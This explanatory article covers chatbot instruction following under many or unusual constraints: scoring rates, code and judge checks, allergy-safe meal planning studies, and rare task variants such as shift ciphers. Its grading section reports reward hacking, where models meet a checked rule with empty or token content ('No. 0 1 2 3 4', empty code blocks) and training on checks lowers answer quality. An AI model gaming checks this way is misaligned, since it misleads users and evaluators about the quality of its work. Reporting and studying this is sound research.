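# Why chatbots are less reliable on requests with many constraints or unusual conditions

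## What counts as a constraint and how success is scored

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that write text one small piece at a time. They handle common requests well but fail more often when a request has many conditions, an unusual condition, or a need that the user doesn't state. Researchers call the ability to meet such requirements instruction following and measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of requests with a procedure for grading the answers.

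If someone asks for a quick weeknight pasta, thousands of recipes would do, and a model will probably succeed by writing out a popular one. The task gets harder if the person adds five conditions: no nuts, one pot, at most eight ingredients, ready in 25 minutes, and exactly six numbered steps. Pesto is ruled out because the usual recipe has pine nuts, and carbonara usually takes a pan as well as a pot. A recipe that meets the first four conditions can still fail at the very end if the model adds a seventh step. The model now has to find a recipe that meets all five conditions, and the most popular recipes may each fail at least one.

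The way chatbots are trained gives some reason to expect trouble with requests that have many constraints or unusual conditions. A language model first learns by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, so it most readily produces what people usually write. Developers then train it to follow instructions, using example answers and people's ratings of its own answers. This second stage makes a large difference. Kutomanov recounts in *Instruction Capacity* (2026) that people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

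### Kinds of condition

A constraint is a condition that an answer must meet. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes constraints from the request itself. For example, if a user asks for a pasta recipe with no nuts, the recipe is the request and "no nuts" is a constraint on it. A constraint is explicit when the user states it.

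An implicit requirement is a condition that the user did not state but that follows from the situation. For example, someone who mentions cooking in a hostel with a single hotplate needs a recipe that doesn't use an oven. According to *ImpRIF* (2026), a paper on training models for such cases, finding these requirements can depend on context, background knowledge or a hidden premise. A conditional requirement applies only when something else is true, as in "if the recipe uses wine, give a substitute". A recipe without wine satisfies that rule without offering a substitute, so a grader must first check whether the rule applies and then whether the answer follows it.

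A request can be hard in several ways, and testing for one kind of difficulty provides little evidence about the others. One kind is having many conditions. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gives a sample request with four: a short essay on renewable energy that avoids the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences, uses no word longer than eight letters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

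A single condition can also be enough, if it is rare. Few people ever write to an exact character count, and in Vasileva's tests the model Grok 4.1 never managed it, even when that was the only rule. It avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time. (Rarity may not be the whole story, since language models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting characters awkward.)

Other conditions need judgement. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, give the example of writing "with a funny tone", which has no exact standard for passing. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) calls constraints on length and keywords "hard" and those on method, style and structure "soft". "Hard" here describes the form of the rule, not how difficult it is to follow.

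### Two success rates

There are two common ways to turn a pile of graded answers into a number. Take m answers with n constraints each, and let sᵢⱼ be 1 if answer i meets its constraint j and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

per-constraint rate = (1/mn) · Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

all-constraints rate = (1/m) · Σᵢ Πⱼ sᵢⱼ

The per-constraint rate is the share of individual constraints met across all answers. The all-constraints rate is the share of answers that meet all their constraints, so an answer that misses even one counts as a failure. Names for these rates vary between papers. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) uses "instruction-level" and "prompt-level" accuracy, respectively, and notes that another benchmark uses "soft" and "hard" satisfaction rates. It helps to check which rate a headline figure reports.

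Imagine ten pasta recipes, each with the five constraints above, and five failures among the fifty checks. The per-constraint rate is 90% however the failures are distributed. If they fall in five different recipes, only five recipes are usable, but if one recipe breaks all five constraints, the other nine are usable. For the person cooking, the all-constraints rate is usually the one that matters, because the right number of steps doesn't make up for a sauce that contains walnuts.

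If failures are independent, meaning that breaking one constraint doesn't change the chance of breaking another, the rate of meeting all the constraints is the product of the rates for each one. A model that meets each of ten constraints 95% of the time will meet all ten about 60% of the time (0.95^10). At 99% each, it will meet all ten about 90% of the time.

Independence is an assumption, though. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives bounds on the joint success rate that hold without it. The paper derives them for a memory task, but the proof works for any set of events. In the worst case, the failures never coincide and their probabilities add up, so with ten rules that each fail 5% of the time, half of all answers break a rule. In the best case, the failures overlap as much as possible, and the joint success rate equals that of the least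 reliable rule.

| Constraints | Rate for each | All met if failures never coincide | All met if failures are independent | All met if failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 75% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 90% | 99% |
| 10 | 95% | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 10 | 90% | 0% | 35% | 90% |

The assumption hardly matters when a chatbot follows each rule 99% of the time, but at 90% you can tell almost nothing from the average rate alone about how many answers are fully right, so that number has to be measured directly.

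Harada and colleagues tested whether models' success on each rule is independent of their success on the others, using models from 2024 and earlier. They first predicted how often a model would follow all ten rules at once by multiplying each rule's success rate when it appeared alone. This prediction was off by 34 percentage points on average. When they instead multiplied each rule's success rate when it appeared with the nine others, the prediction was off by only 2 points. Independence was therefore a decent approximation for these models, as long as the calculation accounted for each rule becoming less reliable when combined with others.

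Vasileva's data, from fifteen mostly newer models, look different at first. When given eight rules, the models met individual rules 41% of the time. Multiplying that rate across all eight predicts that about 0.08% of answers would meet every rule, but 5.7% did. Pooling strong and weak models explains part of this gap, since multiplying out each model's own rate and then averaging gives about 1.5%. The gap also appears within a single model. When given six rules, GPT-5.5 met individual rules 86% of the time, which implies 40% for all six, but it met all six at least half the time.

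Some of these shared failures occur because an answer with the wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that depends on the sentence count. Grading errors can also make rules fail together. Vasileva asked models to wrap their answers in markers, and when DeepSeek V4 Pro left the markers out, the checking code read its working notes as part of the answer and tended to fail all the rules at once. That model's two rates were identical, at 22.4%. Vasileva still describes failures as nearly independent, because the correlation between pairs of rules averages only 0.067. That description is fair for pairs but a poor guide to the chance of meeting eight rules at once, because small correlations add up and some requests are easier than others.

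Constraints can also help or hinder each other. *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) defines the influence of one constraint on another as whether meeting the first raises, lowers or leaves unchanged the expected success on the second. One constraint can affect another without being affected by it. Kutomanov raises a related objection to nearly all tests that keep adding constraints. All the constraints apply to the same text, so each new one narrows the set of answers that the others still allow. The task itself gets harder, and a falling score doesn't separate that added difficulty from any limit in the model. The objection seems right about measurement, but it matters less to the user, who needs the six steps and eight ingredients in the same recipe regardless.

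### Program checks, judge models and rubrics

All these rates depend on judging whether an answer meets a constraint. A program check is fixed code that does this, such as a word counter. Testing chatbots this way goes back to IFEval, a 2023 benchmark by Zhou and colleagues. It contains 541 requests, each with roughly one to three rules drawn from 25 types that code can verify. GPT-4 met 83.6% of the individual rules and met every rule in 76.9% of the requests.

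Checking with code takes little compute and gives the same result every time. On the pasta recipe, code can count six numbered steps without error. It does worse on "no nuts": a search for the letters "nut" flags nutmeg and butternut squash but misses the nuts in a jar of pesto. Code can misjudge even purely formal rules. Zhou and colleagues describe a model that ended an email with the required phrase but put it in bold, so it failed a literal comparison. They added a looser check, which strips such formatting and also tries dropping the first or last line. But this check can pass an answer with the wrong word count if dropping a line happens to correct the count.

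A bigger weakness is that checking only the constraints doesn't measure whether the answer meets the rest of the request. Yoon and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a question with an added rule that the answer contain exactly five numbers. The model returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and got full credit. Without the rule, it had explained the matter properly. Three judge models rated that explanation 9.33 out of 10 and the five-number answer 2.00. In Vasileva's tests, 82% of the answers that passed a rule about including code blocks contained empty ones.

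Developers also train models on such checks, which can teach them the shortcut. When Yoon and colleagues trained small models with the check as the only reward, constraint satisfaction on a harder successor to IFEval rose from 27% to 45%, but the rated quality of the answers fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10.

Scores also depend on how a rule is worded, so a single compliance figure reflects both the rule and its wording. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked nine models for answers of a fixed length and changed only the sentence that stated the length. "Answer using exactly N words" produced 54.9% compliance, while "Avoid using any number of words other than N" produced 33.8%. Negative phrasing was not the only cause of low compliance, since a positive sentence with the number at the end produced 36.7%. Under another rewording, Claude Opus 4.8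 dropped from first place to fifth.

Code can't check many rules. Vasileva had to reject candidates such as keeping a formal tone, making a new argument in each paragraph, and being factually accurate. For these, researchers use a judge model, a language model that reads the answer and decides whether it meets the constraint. A judge can recognize that pesto contains nuts and assess whether 25 minutes is realistic. It can also be wrong, and some judges pass far too many answers. On the same answers to ten-rule requests, GPT-4o passed 66%, while Harada and colleagues' code passed 21%.

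*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tests judges one constraint at a time against human labels. One item asks for two sentences without the letter "e", but the answer mentions a lone tree. A judge should accept the sentence count and the grammar but mark the letter constraint as failed. People marked 555 of the 653 constraints as fully met, so a judge that approved everything would be right 85% of the time. A good overall score can therefore hide poor detection of failures, and Lee and colleagues found that strong judges were not equally reliable on the rarer "no" and "partial" cases.

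*SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, seems to point the other way, since its candidate judges found violations easier to detect than compliance. But those violations came from models told to break the rule, so they were probably obvious. Judges' accuracy also depends on the type of rule. In *IF-RewardBench* (2026), judges did better on rules about numbers and format, which code can often check anyway, than on chained and conditional rules, which often have no such check.

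A rubric is a list of separate yes-or-no criteria for one answer. For the hostel cook, it might ask whether the recipe avoids the oven, whether it needs only one hotplate, and whether every ingredient is free of nuts. Rubrics let a test include implicit requirements, because a person who understands the situation writes them down for the grader while the model being tested still has to infer them. But a rubric covers only what its writer thought of, and someone, usually a judge model, still has to decide whether the answer meets each criterion. Kutomanov cites AdvancedIF, a set of 1,645 conversations with expert-written rubrics of up to 20 criteria, where an answer counts only if it meets them all. Compared with the experts' own verdicts on individual criteria, its judge had an F1 score of 0.723, where 1 would mean no missed or false detections.

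## Recipes and diets for people with food allergies

Even one food allergy can determine whether an answer is useful. A rule such as "no nuts" is harder to follow than to state, because allergens turn up in sauces, stock cubes and drinks, often under unfamiliar names.

### The 2023 test of ChatGPT

In *The credibility of dietary advice formulated by ChatGPT*, Niszczota and Rybicka (2023) asked the chatbot for diets for imaginary people with food allergies, about two months after ChatGPT's release. They requested 56 diets, covering 14 allergens at four levels of difficulty. The allergens included gluten cereals, eggs, milk, peanuts, nuts, sesame and celery. The easiest level was a plain request, while harder requests named two allergens or asked for a low-calorie diet. A dietitian then assessed the diets, mainly on whether each one left out the forbidden food.

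Most of the 56 diets were safe, but accounts differ on how many were not. Niszczota, the lead researcher, told Fox News in an interview republished by the Mammoth Times that four (7.1%) were unsafe. All four were meant to be nut-free but included almond milk. McCarthy (2023), in *AI could democratize nutritional advice, but safety and accuracy must come first*, reports only one unsafe plan, also with almond milk. Niszczota's first-hand count is the better one to use. McCarthy may have counted the mistake once instead of counting each diet that contained it.

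The average of 7.1% may hide a sharper pattern. With one diet per allergen at each of four levels, nuts would be the main allergen in only four diets. If those are the four that failed, ChatGPT got nuts wrong every time and the other thirteen allergens right every time. (Nuts may also have been the second allergen in some other diets, so this is a guess.)

Almond milk is an odd mistake, since the allergen is in the name. One possible explanation is that recipes for people with dietary restrictions often use almond milk, usually to avoid dairy. A model trained on those recipes could easily include it in a diet for any allergy, even a nut allergy. The test wasn't designed to check this explanation.

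The chatbot got portions and calorie counts wrong more often than it included forbidden allergens. Some diets provided too little energy, and most menus came with only general advice to see a health professional and no warning about how few calories they contained. The menus also repeated foods so often that Niszczota doubted anyone would follow them for long. Niszczota acknowledged that the study used few prompts, one chatbot and no follow-up questions. The researchers entered the prompts on 28 January 2023, so the results are now mostly of historical interest.

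### Newer models and an external checker

More recently, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ShanLiangRen*, gave three chatbot models 300 requests for a full day's meals. All three models now have newer versions. The requests combined foods to avoid, preferences, rules about meal structure, and nutrition goals. A specialist with a doctorate in nutrition checked the plans by hand against China's food composition tables. Xie and colleagues built the system shown in the last row of the table.

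| System | Hard constraints met | Nutrient targets met | Plans with complete portions | Seconds per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 60.4% | 85.9% | 46 |
| Gemini-3 | 75.0% | 55.2% | 80.2% | 19 |
| Doubao-seed 2.0 | 87.5% | 61.1% | 79.9% | 27 |
| ShanLiangRen | 100.0% | 78.9% | 100.0% | 61 |

"Hard" here means non-negotiable, and it covers allergies as well as rules such as how many dishes a meal should have. The first column is a per-constraint rate. If misses were independent, someone with three hard constraints would get a plan that met all of them about 67% of the time from GPT-5.4 (0.875³). That estimate may be too low for allergies, which Xie and colleagues don't report separately. A model's plans could meet every allergy constraint while often breaking a rule against repeating staple foods.

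All four scores in that column are exact multiples of one eighth, which would be unlikely if they came from many hundreds of separate constraints. This suggests that the percentages are based on a coarser count than you would expect from 300 cases, so the gap between 75% and 87.5% is less reliable than it seems.

For nutrients, a plan passes if the amount n falls between a lower limit L and an upper limit U. Xie and colleagues also measured how far the failures were from the range:

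deviation = max(0, L − n, n − U) / (U − L)

If the target is 50 to 70 grams of protein, a plan with 60 grams has a deviation of 0 and one with 40 grams has a deviation of 0.5. The average deviation was 0.17 for GPT-5.4 and 0.09 for ShanLiangRen, so chatbots still have trouble with quantities. *Nutrient Calculation Accuracy, Expert-Rated Clinical Appropriateness and Safety Indicators, and Reproducibility*, a test of diet plans for a hormonal disorder, also found important limitations in every model it covered, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the largest nutrient errors overall.

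ShanLiangRen runs on GPT-5.4, so the difference between the first and last rows comes from the software around the model, not from a better model. The model first turns the request into explicit rules. Code then removes everything that breaks those rules from a library of about 1.55 million recipes and 64,000 ingredients, and the model plans meals from what remains. An external checker uses food tables to add up the plan's nutrients and reports each shortfall or excess, and the model makes small changes to fix them. If no plan can meet all the hard constraints, the system keeps the allergy rule, reports the conflict and asks the user to give up a preference.

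With a filter like that, a perfect score on hard constraints is less surprising, and the people who reported it also built the system. The filter also moves the risk to the database, since a gluten filter will miss soy sauce if its entry doesn't mention wheat. Still, removing a forbidden food before the model writes anything seems much more reliable than telling the model to avoid it, however firmly. *Nutrient-Aware Personalized Meal Recommendation Using Structured Food Knowledge and Constraint Verification* makes the same case, arguing that careful prompting reduces dangerous errors but doesn't eliminate them. The evidence it cites is less direct, though. Models went wrong 50% to 82% of the time when given invented medical information, which is a different problem from writing a recipe for someone with a known allergy.

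### A stir-fry without gluten, milk or nuts

Suppose someone asks for a chicken stir-fry without gluten, milk or nuts. A typical version has chicken, peppers and broccoli in soy sauce and cornflour, with cashews on top and egg noodles underneath. The milk rule changes almost nothing, because stir-fries rarely contain milk. The nut rule excludes the cashews. The gluten rule affects both the noodles and the soy sauce, because egg noodles normally contain wheat and most soy sauce is made from soybeans fermented with wheat.

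A careful cook would first drop the cashews and noodles, then check every bottled or packaged ingredient. Tamari, a soy sauce with little or no wheat, can replace ordinary soy sauce if the label says it is gluten-free. Oyster sauce may contain wheat, and a stock cube may contain wheat or milk. Many people who say "no nuts" also mean peanuts, although peanuts are legumes and Niszczota and Rybicka's list counts them as a separate allergen. Unless the cook can ask, they should leave out both nuts and peanuts.

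The cook then has to consider what each missing ingredient did for the dish. Toasted pumpkin seeds can replace the crunch of the cashews. Rice noodles soak up the sauce much as egg noodles do, but they turn to mush if they are boiled for as long. Finally, the cook rereads the whole recipe in case the last line still calls for chopped peanuts.

A chatbot can fail at any of these points, and the evidence is much better for some of the failures than for others.

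The simplest error is that the model puts back a forbidden ingredient that the dish usually contains. For example, it leaves cashews out of the ingredient list but adds them in step five, or serves the dish on egg noodles because most recipes do. The model is repeating what is common in its training text. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, measured this tendency in a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Agarwal chose five ingredients to ban: garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar. When asked what it would put in each of 100 dishes, the model left out all five in only 4% of them. The question didn't mention the ban, so the result shows how rarely an ordinary recipe would comply by chance, rather than how well the model follows instructions.

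Agarwal then used two methods to train the model to avoid the five ingredients. The first involved automatically replacing each banned ingredient in the model's own recipes (olive oil for butter, coconut aminos for soy sauce) and training the model on the edited versions. The second rewarded the model according to how many of the five a recipe left out. Both worked, and the model left out all five in about 90% of the dishes after the first method and about 92% after the second.

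The training also made the model worse at describing normal cooking. When asked what a professional chef would use, the model named at least one of the banned ingredients in 93% of dishes before training, but in only 36% after training with the first method and 14% with the second. Agarwal attributes the larger drop to the reward, which penalized naming the ingredients in any context, whether the model was describing its own recipe or someone else's. That would be a serious flaw for a person with an allergy, who also needs to know when a restaurant's version of a dish contains butter. When Agarwal tried a reward that distinguished the two contexts, the model could still describe normal cooking, but it left out all five ingredients in only about 3% of its own dishes.

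The measurements of the first error consist of four unsafe diets from 2023 and a strong tendency in a small model. There is still no current error rate for people who state their allergy, and no count of how often a recipe drops an ingredient from the list but still uses it in the method.

The second error is missing a hidden allergen, such as the wheat in soy sauce. People also find these hard to spot. *Developing a Measure to Assess General Knowledge for Coeliac Disease* uses a questionnaire in which people sort foods, including soy sauce, malt vinegar and imitation seafood, by whether they suit a gluten-free diet.

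*Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbots' memory with 125 tasks in which a fact about the user should change the answer to a later question that doesn't mention it. In one task, a person with a tree-nut allergy asks for a macaron recipe, and macarons contain almond flour. When the fact was in its context, GPT-5-mini took it into account in 84% of the tasks.

Many chatbots with long-term memory store facts about the user separately and fetch only the notes that resemble the new message. A note about an allergy doesn't resemble a question about macarons, so the model never receives it. Li and colleagues tested six memory systems, and none applied the relevant fact in more than 14.4% of the tasks, even though the best of them could recall it every time when asked directly. Always including the user's facts in the model's input raised the figure to 68.8%.

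The tasks cover ten areas of life, and GPT-5-mini both wrote and graded the answers, so 84% isn't a success rate for hidden allergens. But the result suggests that models often have the necessary knowledge and fail because the relevant fact isn't stated in the request. Anyone with an allergy should therefore repeat it in each new request. A correct answer to "what am I allergic to?" is poor evidence that the next recipe will be safe.

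Chatbots sometimes make this error even when the condition is stated plainly. In *Med-Diet*, a study of meal plans for chronic diseases, GPT-4o sometimes suggested foods such as kelp soup, which is rich in iodine, to patients with an overactive thyroid. *Using a Large Language Model Chatbot for Allergen Avoidance Counseling* found a similar risk for people with skin allergies, because ChatGPT may recommend products that contain the named allergen or an ingredient that sets off the same reaction. These documented cases make the soy sauce error very believable, but they don't show how often a current chatbot would make it.

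Tests on coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten that requires a strict lifelong diet, are closely related but don't answer that question either. Bertin, Branchi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of Large Language Models in Providing Evidence-Based Patient Education*, put 20 patient questions to three chatbots in early 2025. Six specialists rated every answer without knowing which chatbot wrote it. They flagged misinformation in 13.3% of the ratings for Gemini 2.0, 23.3% for ChatGPT-4 and 24.2% for Claude 3.7, and the differences may be due to chance. These are percentages of ratings, so the share of answers that were wrong could be different. The chatbots were also giving general advice, and it is easier to include an ingredient that contains gluten, such as soy sauce, by mistake in a recipe.

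The third error is choosing a substitute that doesn't work as the original ingredient does. Agarwal's automatic replacements show how this could happen. Olive oil can replace butter in a pan sauce, but it won't make puff pastry rise in layers. Garlic was replaced with asafoetida, a pungent resin that manufacturers often sell mixed with wheat flour, so the substitute could be more harmful than garlic to someone with coeliac disease. A program that searches for the five banned words would pass both recipes.

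This error is plausible but essentially unmeasured, because none of these studies involved cooking the food. *A Survey on Food Ingredient Substitutions* (2025) lists allergy-safe alternatives among the aims of substitution research, and notes that the datasets come mainly from recipe websites and from users' comments and ratings. Comments that a replacement worked are decent evidence about common replacements, but they are much less useful for an unusual combination of restrictions, because few people have tried the dish and fewer have written about it.

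### Common restrictions, rare ones and checking a finished recipe

If chatbots depend on what people commonly write, they should do worse with restrictions that rarely appear in their training data. The nearest thing to a test is *KERL* (2025), a system that recommends existing recipes using a small language model and a structured database of food facts. Its F1 score (1 is perfect) was 0.98 for vegan recipes, 0.97 for egg-free, 0.95 for nut-free, 0.87 for gluten-free and 0.67 for dairy-free. The paper attributes the dairy-free result to a shortage of training examples.

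That fits the explanation, but only loosely, because dairy-free examples are rare in the training set even though many people avoid dairy. The system's dairy-free measures are also all 0.667, which looks like the result of having only a handful of test questions. A proper comparison would ask chatbots to write recipes for common and rare allergies of similar difficulty, such as milk and lupin, but no one seems to have run that experiment yet. Matching the difficulty would also be hard. Lupin, a legume that some bakers use as flour, is rare in recipes, so a model could leave it out even if the request didn't mention the allergy.

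A chatbot could also check a recipe after writing it. That helps only if models can recognize an unsuitable recipe, which is a different skill from writing a suitable one. In *Investigating the Ability of Large Language Models to Analyze Recipes for Diabetes*, Venkataramanan, Luthra and colleagues (2026) tested nine older models on 7,607 recipes, about half of them suitable for people with diabetes. The models answered yes or no to whether a recipe was suitable, given either the recipe alone, the recipe with dietary guidelines, or the recipe with guidelines and examples of foods in each category.

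Llama 3.1 70B did best in the third condition. Its accuracy rose from 69% with the recipe alone to 83% with the guidelines and 85% with the examples. Most of the improvement came from rejecting fewer suitable recipes. The model approved 40% of suitable recipes with the recipe alone and 79% with the examples. But the share of its approved recipes that were suitable fell from 96% to 91%. That may be an acceptable tradeoff for diabetes, but it probably isn't for a nut allergy, where wrongly approving one recipe matters far more than wrongly rejecting several.

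More guidance didn't help every model. Mistral 7B fell from 84% to 77% when given the guidelines and recovered only to 79% with the examples. Some of the other figures can't be right as printed. ChatGPT-3.5 is reported to have an accuracy of 74%, even though half of its approvals were wrong and it missed half of the suitable recipes. On an evenly split set, those two error rates imply an accuracy of about 50%. The labels are also rough, because Venkataramanan and colleagues picked the unsuitable recipes by searching for words such as "cookies", "syrup" and "baked", which could mislabel a suitable recipe for baked fish.

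### Users' experience and the comparison with people

Most users seem to feel differently. Oman Observer's *Should you take nutrition advice from a chatbot?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, drew on overwhelmingly positive stories from more than 500 readers who had used chatbots for nutrition. A 76-year-old vegan whose doctor had suggested chicken and steak got menus based on lentils and quinoa. A teacher with heart disease used Claude to plan her weekly meals, felt better within a week and lost ten pounds in two months.

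The bad experiences in the report often involved information missing from the conversation or a diet that was too restrictive. One man followed a chatbot's high-fat, low-carbohydrate diet for several weeks before remembering that his doctor had told him to limit animal protein because of kidney stones. A dietitian described a patient who, after many conversations with ChatGPT, ate only papaya, spinach, chicken and eggs for months and suffered fatigue and hair loss. The report includes no allergy case. Readers who volunteer their stories aren't a representative sample, and people can be happy with a menu without noticing that it lacks a nutrient, though an allergic reaction would be harder to miss.

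Cookbooks, websites and dietitians make mistakes too, which is an obvious objection to this research. *Assessment of Knowledge of Celiac Disease and Associated Conditions Among Dietitians* surveyed 264 dietitians in Jordan. Nearly all (93.6%) knew that the treatment for celiac disease is a strict gluten-free diet for life. But only 42.4% knew that a list of ingredients including corn oil, tomato paste and citric acid was safe, and only 18.9% knew the US limit for a "gluten-free" label, which is 20 parts of gluten per million. Bertin and colleagues cite a survey in which almost a fifth of health professionals wrongly believed that pseudocereals, such as quinoa and buckwheat, contain gluten.

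Many of these mistakes are overcautious. A dietitian who wrongly forbids quinoa makes a patient's diet less varied, whereas a chatbot that puts almond milk in a nut-free diet can put the patient in hospital. But about one in ten of the dietitians in Jordan made a riskier mistake and failed to choose the answer that ruled out barley, pasta and wheat biscuits together. A multiple-choice test is also weak evidence of what a dietitian would do when seeing a patient and reading a food label.

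Some studies have compared chatbots directly with people on other kinds of dietary advice. *ChatGPT-4o and 4o1 Preview as Dietary Support Tools* cites a 2025 review of 24 studies of ChatGPT's dietary advice, five of which compared it with human dietitians. The results vary with the task. *Large language models in clinical nutrition* (Belkhouribchia and Pen, 2025) lists a study in which ChatGPT did better than dietitians on five of eight common nutrition questions. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Support Dietetic Practice* reports that ChatGPT's recommendations for ketogenic diets overlapped with a dietitian's by 80.7%, with disagreements over root vegetables and dried beans.

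Chatbots did worse on full meal plans. In *Artificial intelligence diet plans underestimate nutrient intake compared to dietitians in adolescents*, five chatbots planned three days of meals for fictional 15-year-olds who were overweight or obese. The chatbots' menus contained about 700 fewer calories a day than a dietitian's, according to the Oman Observer. The researchers warned that teenagers who followed these menus for long could develop malnutrition and eating disorders.

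None of these comparisons asked a chatbot and a dietitian for recipes for the same allergy and then checked both sets for the allergen. Without such a test, the objection is a fair reason not to assume that people would do better, but it can't show that chatbots are as safe. Apart from their authors' knowledge, cookbooks have the advantage that thousands of people use the same recipe, so a reader who spots a problem ingredient such as soy sauce can warn the others, while a chatbot may write a new recipe for each person who asks.

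## Familiar questions with one condition changed

Puzzles and school exercises are better than allergy recipes for testing whether rarity itself causes mistakes, because researchers can change one condition, keep the difficulty about the same, and know the only correct answer. In recipes, common and rare restrictions are hard to match for difficulty.

### Common and rare versions of the same task

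*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) argues in detail that language models do worse on what is rare in their training text. It starts from the idea that a system's quirks reflect the problem it first developed to solve. For example, people get back pain partly because the human spine evolved from one suited to walking on four legs. Language models learned to predict the next word of Internet text (autoregression), so they should show traces of that training even in tasks such as arithmetic, where the probability of the text ought to be irrelevant.

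McCoy and colleagues predict that a model's accuracy will depend on how common the task is, how probable the correct output is as a piece of text, and, to a lesser extent, how probable the input is. Because they predict only what is harder for a model, not what is impossible, they could use plain questions that didn't ask the models to work step by step.

One of their tests uses shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. To decode a message with a shift of two, you move every letter back two places, so "Ygnn, kh vjga fqp'v eqog, uq dg kv" becomes "Well, if they don't come, so be it." GPT-4 answered "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it."

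GPT-4 decoded the same sentence perfectly when the shift was thirteen. The method is the same for both shifts, and thirteen takes more counting, if anything. But people use a shift of thirteen to hide spoilers on online forums, and it is about 60 times more common in Internet text than a shift of two.

The pattern held over 100 sentences for each shift. GPT-4 decoded 82% of them with a shift of one, the usual textbook example, 76% with a shift of three, which Julius Caesar used, and at least half with a shift of thirteen. It decoded only 2% with a shift of two and less than 3% with any other shift, even though every request named the shift and included an example.

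In another test, GPT-4 had to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. It was right 33% of the time. When it had to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, a formula with no special meaning, it was never right. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on five of the pairs.

| Task | Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of one | 82% | Shift of two | 2% |
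| Multiply and add | 9/5, then 32 | 33% | 7/5, then 31 | 0% |
| Form a word from a list of words | First letters | 76% | Second letters | 3% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse order | 32% |
| Write in Pig Latin | Words end in "ay" | 39% | Words end in "uv" | 13% |

Some of the rare versions might just be harder, and sorting is a good way to check. Alphabetical order is about 150 times more common in Internet text than reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending numerical order are about equally common. GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82% of the time in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so working backwards wasn't what made reverse alphabetical order difficult.

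How common a cipher is doesn't perfectly predict GPT-4's accuracy on it. A shift of thirteen is by far the most common cipher in the text that McCoy and colleagues searched, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of one and three. OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so they searched a public collection of web pages instead, and the ciphers may appear in different proportions in the actual training data.

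### Why a probable answer can beat the right one

It's easy to see why practice on a task would help. The effect of the output is less obvious, since a cipher has only one correct solution and it shouldn't matter whether that solution is a likely sentence. McCoy and colleagues explain it with Bayes' rule. Choosing the most likely output for a given input means choosing the one with the highest value of

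P(input | output) × P(output)

The first term says how well a candidate sentence accounts for the cipher text, and the second how common the sentence is in general. For a model that decodes perfectly, the first term is zero for every wrong sentence, so the second has no effect. But if the model is unsure about a few letters, several sentences remain possible. Suppose the correct one fits the cipher text five times as well as a wrong one, but the wrong one is twenty times as common. The wrong sentence then wins by four to one. (McCoy and colleagues don't claim that models actually compute these two terms, only that their behaviour should look as if they did.)

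GPT-4 behaved much as this predicts. When each letter was shifted by thirteen places, it decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of scrambled ones such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Its mistakes often made the text more normal, such as changing the name "Annathon" to "Annabeth". Asked to reverse a list of words, it succeeded 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% when it wasn't.

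An unusual condition can therefore cause errors in two ways. The model has had less training on the task, and the correct answer is less probable as text than the usual answer. For example, a stir-fry recipe without soy sauce is less probable than one with it, even if every step is easy.

### Changed rules and changed numbers

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) changed a rule that people normally take for granted in familiar tasks. One task was addition in base 9, which has no digit 9. In base 9, 27 means two nines plus seven (25 in ordinary numbers) and 62 means six nines plus two (56). The total is 81, or nine nines, which is written as 100 in base 9. Other tasks used a version of the programming language Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero, or asked for logical conclusions from false premises, such as "corgis are reptiles".

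GPT-4 scored over 95% on ordinary addition but below 20% on addition in base 9, according to The Decoder's *Language models like GPT-4 memorize more than they reason, study finds*. Across the study's eleven tasks, models did worse under the changed rules but usually better than chance, so they had some general ability as well as memorized answers. McCoy and colleagues consider these results a special case of their own findings. GPT-4 did better with a common formula for multiplying and adding than with a less common one, even though neither is a default.

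*Can Large Language Models Reason?* describes an earlier study by Razeghi and colleagues of models whose training text was public. Some of the models were much better at arithmetic with numbers that appeared often in that text.

In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues made a related test called GSM-Symbolic from school maths problems. They kept the structure of each problem but changed the names and numbers, and in some versions added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. Models of the time did worse with new numbers and even worse with the extra clause. Changing the numbers doesn't make a type of problem rare, so the first drop is better evidence that models had partly memorized particular problems. The extra clause tests whether a model can ignore irrelevant information, which is a separate skill.

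### What reasoning models changed

All of these results are now out of date. The first big change came with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated several of the paired tests on o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The gap between common and rare versions almost disappeared. o1 formed words from first letters 100% of the time and from second letters 99.9%, compared with 76% and 3% for GPT-4.

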